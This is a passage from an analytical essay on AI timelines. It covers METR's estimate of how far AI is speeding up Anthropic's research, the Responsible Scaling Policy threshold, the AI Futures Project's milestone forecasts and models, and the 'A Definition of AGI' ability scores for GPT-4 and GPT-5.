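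Research needs computing power as well as work, because someone has to test the ideas. Greenblatt's simple model, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a convenient illustration:

$$P=L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here $P$ is the pace of progress in software, $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments, each set at 1 before AI began to help. If $C$ stays at 1 and $P$ has to reach 1.74, then $L$ has to reach $1.74^{1/0.55}$, or about 2.7. Labour has to grow more than progress because researchers with more ideas to test still have to wait for the same chips. The exponents are assumptions, and if each were 0.5, $L$ would have to reach about 3.

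Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the argument. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She points out that models improve through better software and more training compute, and that only the software has sped up. If each used to supply half of the progress, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 and, assuming equal exponents for labour and experiments, squares those figures to get an uplift of 4 to 9.

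She then adds that ideas get harder to find. A company that improves its software faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs ever more labour to keep the new pace. Her final estimate is an uplift of around 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right. In the spring, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, objecting to the sample size and framing, among other things, and citing its own earlier research that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. The agreement between 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports Cotra's calculation.

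Another estimate starts from the amount of code written. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. In July, METR (2026) published a calculation using a standard economic model, which gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8, if the engineers used to spend half of their time coding. This assumes that the new lines are as good as the old ones and that AI helps with nothing else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Counting AI's help with other work would raise the estimate. An uplift of 3 in the spring could have reached 10 by October only if it grew very quickly.

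Tadepalli disputes the assumption that computing power stayed fixed. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out the chips used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and experiments doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone makes it only 1.46 times as fast. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speedup, which reduces AI's share from METR's 80% to 44%.

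An estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI should probably treat those extra chips as part of AI's contribution, since the company would have had less use for them otherwise. But an estimate of how much research AI itself is doing should leave them out, and that estimate is closer to what the AI-research definition is about.

### A threshold based on speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to decide when its models need stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches this threshold when it sees overall capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research,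 rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

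In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies use such filings to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, so the statement is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere.

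Cotra believes that Anthropic has already met the policy's threshold, since METR found that the pace had doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. Her claim about the cause is well supported, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible explanation. AI's 1.74-fold speedup would not be enough if AI had to double the pace by itself, but on her summary of the policy it doesn't have to.

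Her case that the pace has doubled is less secure. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate of earlier years, while METR compared it with a period that included a slow stretch. The policy also concerns overall capabilities, while METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. A faster baseline or slower progress on other tasks could bring the factor below 2. Anthropic may well have crossed the threshold, but estimates from 1.3 to 3 are still credible, and nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

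Cotra cares about the threshold because the gains could compound, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again. She writes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. This is I. J. Good's argument with a measured starting speed, and it has the same gap, since she also points out that ideas get harder to find, which would work against compounding. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other things.

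### Faster research is not better researchers

DNA sequencing machines made geneticists much faster, but that doesn't make the machines better geneticists. AI could speed up AI research in a similar way. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours on a project, six writing code and four deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the coding instantly but can do none of the rest, the project takes four hours, and the researcher is 2.5 times as fast. If nine of the ten hours were coding, the same AI would make the researcher ten times as fast. Even Cotra's estimated uplift of 10 is therefore compatible with AI that can't do the remaining tenth of the job, which may be the hardest part.

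METR's findings suggest that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. By that account, Anthropic's AI does not meet the AI-research definition, even if the company has passed its own threshold. Forecasters who are predicting a doubling in the pace of research could date it to 2026, but those waiting for AI to beat the researchers could not yet give a date.

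A small speedup would also not prove that the AI was inferior to human researchers. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as much labour with no extra chips makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, so a company whose AI surpassed all of its researchers might see a fairly modest acceleration.

Some of Anthropic's internal tests are closer to measuring skill. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a test of making training code run faster, results rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview. These are large gains at real parts of the job, but showing that AI is better than a good engineer would require comparing the 76% with the engineer's success rate on the same tasks in the same time. Making code run faster is also unusually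 easy to judge, since anyone can time the result.

A direct test would give an AI system and a team of strong researchers without AI the same goal, the same computing power and a few months, and then compare the models they produced. That would be expensive, but a laboratory could test judgment more cheaply. It could ask the AI and its researchers to rank a hundred proposed experiments by how useful they will be, run them all, and see whose ranking was closer to the results. If the AI kept winning, and its choices held up when the company trained a large model, that would be good evidence that it was better than people at the part of research they still do. Anthropic could also check whether its projects that AI runs alone do as well as those that people steer. If human direction stopped improving the results, the AI would have caught up with people, regardless of the pace of progress.

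Benchmarks can't replace such tests, because a benchmark needs tasks whose answers someone can check fairly soon. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and part of the skill is finding a question nobody has specified. Benchmarks can also understate progress, since a model that already passes nearly everything has little room to improve its score. METR notes that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, drew on METR's tests of public models and warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

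## The AI Futures Project: dates for a superhuman AI researcher and for broader abilities

The pace of research doesn't show when AI will surpass the researchers, so forecasters have to estimate that date separately. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published four sets of forecasts since December 2025. Its members have largely stopped using the term AGI and instead forecast several more precisely defined milestones. One is close to the AI-research definition, and another is close to the human-like definition but doesn't require a body, so the forecasts show how far apart in time the same people expect the two to be.

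### Five milestones

The definitions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The easiest milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. This definition compares AI alone with people alone. Suppose a company could write 100 programs a month with engineers and no AI, 100 with AI and no engineers, and 300 with both. Its AI would qualify, even though firing the engineers would cut output by two-thirds.

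A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's best researcher. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A company would choose such an AI, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher is the project's version of the definition of AGI as automating AI research.

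The Superintelligent AI Researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the median one. The model measures these gaps in standard deviations. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 6 above the best researcher, or 9 above the median. If ability were normally distributed, about one person in nine billion billion would be that good.

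Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In the model's hypothetical test for it, an AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The AI must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time. This test looks easier to meet than the definition, because most remote workers are not top experts. Few remote bookkeepers are among the best in the world, for example, so an AI could replace nearly all of them and still be worse than the best.

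Superintelligence must exceed the best human at the same jobs by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

The dates for "AGI" in the group's charts are dates for TED-AI, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A system could reach any of the five milestones without a body, since even the broadest test covers only remote work.

### Extending the trend in coding

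The December model starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate. A forecaster guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extends the trend in horizons until it reaches that length.

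Suppose the coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and horizons double every four months. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes $\log_2(2000/12)\approx 7.4$ doublings, or about two and a half years. Requiring three working years instead of one would add only six months. Uncertainty about the starting point matters more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly, and the two ends are more than a year of progress apart. (The model uses a success rate of 80%, at which horizons are shorter, but the arithmetic is the same.)

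The shape of the trend can matter even more. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. They reason that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length, whereas a horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, any number of doublings fits into 40 months. When Kokotajlo assumed a constant pace and kept his other estimates, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. Their argument is a good reason to expect the trend to accelerate eventually, but forecasters can't use it to work out when that will happen.

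Horizons also depend on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, they are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a third to half as long on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal work. He calculates that, at 80% success, extrapolations from METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

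If horizons double every four months, a factor of two or three delays the Automated Coder by about half a year at most, but a factor of 33 delays it by 20 months. Naam compares real work with extrapolated horizons, not measured ones, so some of his gap may come from the extrapolation. Either way, horizons on benchmark tasks probably overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in a company's everyday work.

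The model also adjusts the simple trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, which delays the Automated Coder, and for AI speeding up the research, which makes it arrive sooner. It then runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of dates gives the probabilities.

### Research taste and the feedback loop

Automated coding speeds up research only until the company runs short of chips for experiments. Progress then depends heavily on which experiments the company runs, so the second stage of the model covers research taste, the skill of choosing them well. By August 2026 Lifland estimated that the best researcher's taste yields about four times as much value per experiment as the median researcher's.

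The time from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher depends partly on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automatic, and partly on how fast that taste improves. There is far less evidence about taste than about coding. In August the AI Futures Project drew on early results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 roughly matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how fast taste improves.

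In the third stage AI does all the research. This is I. J. Good's feedback loop, and the model adds a number for the part he left open. The number, $b$, is the length of each doubling of research speed divided by the length of the doubling before it:

$$b=2^{1/r-1}$$

Here $r$ is above 1 if AI's research improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, and below 1 if it doesn't. *AI 2027* used a $b$ of about 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, the next two take about 8 and 6 months, and all the doublings, however many there are, finish within three years and four months. In the December model, Lifland's median estimates gave a $b$ of about 1.2 when only taste improves. The doublings then take 12, 14, 17 months and so on, so the explosion slows down. But $b$ was below 1 in 38% of the simulations.

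Progress does not stop permanently after a fizzle in this model, because the company keeps buying chips. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years, and a 30% chance within one. The model's figures were 43% and 26%. He raised them mainly because AI might also speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out.

### The forecasts from December to August

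Each forecaster puts in their own estimates and then adjusts the result by judgment. Their median dates for the Automated Coder moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Brendan Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | – | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Most of this change came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence. For example, the older model left out the growing difficulty of improving software and overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The change applies to the model's date for coding, not to anyone's date for AGI. Lifland had distrusted the older model and expected full automation of coding in 2030, so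 his own forecast moved by only about two years.

By April the forecasts had moved the other way. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by half a year, so a fair part of his shift came from a new opinion about how much ability an Automated Coder needs.

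In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. They later revised this estimate to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

### A simpler model with a later date

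Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had objected in February to how much the AI Futures Model depended on time horizons. One of the model's 33 parameters sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get faster or slower, and Kwa found that changing it could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well, since time horizons are themselves poorly defined.

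His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. Its main equation is

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

$S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is human labour, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further improvement gets harder. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour when AI does half of all tasks, and 100 times as much when AI does 99%. Better software and more computing power then raise $f$, which speeds up software research further.

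If computing power stays the same and $\alpha$ is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times as much labour makes research only about 2.5 times as fast. The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032.

That is not a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because people still do the last 1% of the work, which might include the most important decisions. In Kwa's model, AI never takes over everything. He also left out superhuman research taste. Both choices were deliberately conservative, and he put little weight on the exact year, having spent about 15 hours on the project. His more robust conclusion is that any reasonable model should predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

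### Uplift and revenue

By August the AI Futures Project had similar doubts about time horizons, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. They prefer the method based on uplift, which they measure for coding alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

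Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

$$5\times\log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right)\approx 21\text{ months},$$

which gives May 2028. The answer depends a good deal on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. METR's study of developers had found between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably underestimated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had put their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

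For the revenue method, the forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they can estimate when the index will reach the level that matches that revenue. But revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability, because it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve its customers.

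Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident in it. The agreement is fairly weak confirmation, since he chose the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project concedes that subconscious bias may have influenced its choices. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before setting their parameters, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his own uplift parameters.

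From August on, every forecast assumes that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. The group had been unclear about this before, so a small part of the change in its forecasts since April may come from clarifying this assumption.

### November: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, and this changed the forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. On 10 November they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

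The change is larger than it looks because the headline milestone also changed. Kokotajlo's August date of November 2027 was for the Automated Coder. He had given the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group.

The November post gives these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| What the forecasters extended | Date |
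|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of their uplift, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The extra research uplift that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of the feedback loop | sometime in 2027 |
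| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The straight line for research taste gives a date in 2027 even if AI doesn't accelerate research any further, because the recent pace is faster than the group had assumed. The mid-2028 date could be too early, because employees may overestimate their uplift, or too late, because uplift may grow faster than exponentially. The calculation based on the index gives December if the employees' estimates are right, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier and all of the speed-up has come since. Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

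Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, either METR's estimate or the company's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, several of the dates would be later.

The forecasters got the February date by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's result and looking at what happened next in them. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model in August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 was less than 4%, which would be fewer than 400 out of 10,000 simulations. When the forecasters also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the growth between May and November was slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

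Filtering is sensible if the model is accurate and something unlikely happened, but it's much less reliable if the model is wrong, because the surviving simulations may match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons. There is some sign that they do. In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training.

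Lifland and colleagues accept that the August model was wrong, but they tried changing both its parameters and its structure and reached no strong conclusions about why. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone. That would fit the model's history. In December the group sharply cut its estimate of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding, which moved the coding date about two years later, and that cut may have been too large.

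Outdated inputs may also have contributed. Halstead had noted in August that the model's figures for computing power and staff were from the previous December, and that rumoured gains in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) might make progress unusually fast in 2026. But those gains would explain faster progress in general better than they would explain a larger contribution from AI.

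In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) moved in the same direction but not as far, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the METR report should not have surprised people so much, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. Both forecasts are for the same event, so this is a real but fairly small disagreement about AI.

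### From the best researcher to the best at everything

The November post gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, summarizes this as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. But TED-AI only has to match the top experts, while the project defines superintelligence as AI far above them. A 35% chance also means TED-AI is more likely not to arrive by then. Mowshowitz describes the milestones separately, but elsewhere in the same post he calls both the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI superintelligence.

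Press reports in November, such as Croxton's, that superintelligence might come as soon as 2027 accurately reflect what some experts consider possible. But the AI Futures Project thinks 2027 will probably bring the Superhuman AI Researcher. It gives TED-AI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year and considers superintelligence harder still to achieve. The project's headline, which announced an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, probably made it harder for readers to distinguish these milestones.

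The forecasters expect the milestones to come close together. Suppose someone gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. TED-AI should not come first, because AI that matches top experts at virtually everything also matches them at AI research. So in two-thirds of the cases where the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, TED-AI, which equals the best lawyers, economists and accountants, must also arrive that year.

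The model offers little support for such a quick step. The AI Futures Project warned in December that its conversion of research ability into general ability was "very rough". Tadepalli adds that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI research will be automated but think that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. The report shouldn't change their minds. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible, though he says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

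Mowshowitz expects the step to be quick, because a company could use its Superhuman AI Researcher to build AI that is better at everything else. That is reasonable for work where AI can practise and check its answers immediately, as in much of programming, but less convincing for a job such as advising a business on whether to enter a new market. The Superhuman AI Researcher might find a way for AI to learn from fewer examples of such advice, but it could still take years to find out whether the advice was good.

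## Scoring AI on the full range of human mental abilities

The broader milestones in the AI Futures Project's forecasts compare AI with people at their jobs. Psychologists who measure human intelligence usually test underlying abilities, such as memory and reasoning. In October 2025, 33 researchers and technologists proposed testing AI the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

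"A Definition of AGI" turns the human-like definition into a test scored from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the definition.

### Where the ten abilities come from

The theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, after three psychologists. It rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining why people's scores on different tests are correlated. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that all the tests draw on one general ability, which he called $g$.

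If $g$ is all that the tests share, the correlation between two tests $j$ and $k$ is

$$r_{jk}=\lambda_j\lambda_k$$

where $\lambda_j$, the loading of a test, is its own correlation with $g$. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for reading and 0.6 for rotating shapes in one's head. Vocabulary and reading should then correlate at 0.56, and vocabulary and rotation at 0.48. If vocabulary and reading turn out to correlate at 0.75 while the other pairs behave as predicted, those two tests must share something besides $g$, which one might call verbal ability.

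Repeating this with many tests yields a hierarchy. Carroll put $g$ at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as memory span at the bottom. McGrew merged this scheme with Cattell and Horn's, and his list has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this merged scheme.

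The correlations between test scores are well established, but their cause is disputed. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that $g$ may be a useful summary without being a real thing in the brain, since scores would also correlate if the tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Defining AGI doesn't require resolving this dispute, because the definition needs only the list of abilities.

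### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 could do

Hendrycks and colleagues settled on ten broad abilities, gave each a tenth of the total, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
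| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hear two sequences of notes and say whether they match | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a new acquaintance's hobby two days later | 0 | 0 |
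| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the scores gave GPT-5 58%, 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning.

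A system sometimes has to perform better than the average person to get full marks. In one set of reasoning puzzles, it gets half marks for beating the average person and full marks only for reaching the 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person rather than anyone with a degree, so most well-educated adults would probably score below that.

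Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. To test it, the examiner has to start a new session and disable external tools such as internet search. In one test, the AI meets several invented people, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then has to say which person is the botanist. In another, a user mentions a change in weight and, after the AI has gone through a week's worth of experiences, asks for a calculation that depends on that change. GPT-5 failed these tests because its training had ended and nothing a user told it changed what it had learned. The hypothetical system Q, which had to be told about the filing system again on Tuesday, would fail for the same reason.

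Many of the other missing points involve sight, sound or false recall. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, discusses them in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article he wrote with a journalist (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). The article reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, where people average 88.9% and a model from the year before scored 43.8%. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. GPT-5 also made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts.

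Some of AI models' apparent reasoning errors may come from misreading images. On a visual reasoning test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as written descriptions instead of images, and with the descriptions they scored higher than most people.

### Scores since GPT-5

The 57% is still the newest full score. In August 2026 the project site of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a November 2026 paper still used the same figures. OpenAI and others have tested GPT-6 Astra on reasoning, computer use, science and much else, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that nobody had directly evaluated it on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

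Newer models would almost certainly do better. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, running inside software that lets it work as an agent, to improve on GPT-5, especially in memory, but he doubted it would reach 100% on every ability.

The gains could not come from mathematics, though, because GPT-5 already had full marks there. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, would add no points. Since the scale stops at the level of a proficient adult, it shows where AI falls short of people but not how far it has passed them elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observed that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still not reliably tell the time, an uneven profile that researchers call "jagged".

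In October 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except long-term memory, which would need a breakthrough, though perhaps no bigger than the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. He wrote in a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

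### Whether strengths can make up for a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking a plain average of the ten scores, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest can limit the whole. Fourati replaces the average with the generalised mean:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At $p=1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At $p=-1$ the result is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls further it approaches the lowest score.

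A system with nine perfect scores and one zero has an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together. If the lowest score is 10% instead of zero, the arithmetic mean is 91%, the geometric mean 79% and the harmonic mean 53%.

Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

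GPT-5's combined score of 24% depends heavily on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be exactly zero. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces any zero with one millionth, which prevents a single zero from making the whole mean zero. If the replacement were one hundredth, the same test scores would give a geometric mean of about 39% and a combined score of about 36%.

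Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and there's no reason for it to match a percentage on another measure.

The geometric mean gives absurd results when applied to people. A blind person would score zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, even though blind people clearly have general intelligence. Dividing abilities more finely makes the problem worse. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score drops from 70% to 19%, largely because the model failed the card-sorting task.

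But Fourati is right that a score of 90% would be misleading for a system with no lasting memory. Under equal weights, a system loses ten points for either blindness or amnesia, though amnesia would probably rule out many more jobs. Better weights would reflect how much each ability matters in practice, which researchers don't yet know.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They use the same example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and write that it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. So they publish the full profile of scores alongside the total.

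The dispute also matters more for describing progress than for defining AGI. AGI requires 100%, which under any of these means requires a perfect score on every ability. Even Khoja's threshold of 95% is fairly strict. A system above it has lost fewer than five points in total, so it must have more than half marks on every ability, and its geometric mean can't be below 93%.

### Abilities that go together in people

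An intelligence test can be short because human abilities correlate. Someone who can define difficult words will probably also be good at remembering a list, so a few tests give a fair idea of their other abilities. The same inference would fail badly for GPT-5, which gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

Krakauer treated each AI model as a person taking a set of tests and looked for correlations in the scores. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in people. Part of this pattern arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, and removing the trend over time reduced the share to 77%. Training on much the same text may also make models' scores rise and fall together. The higher share therefore may not mean that AI has more general intelligence, in the psychologists' sense,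 than humans do.

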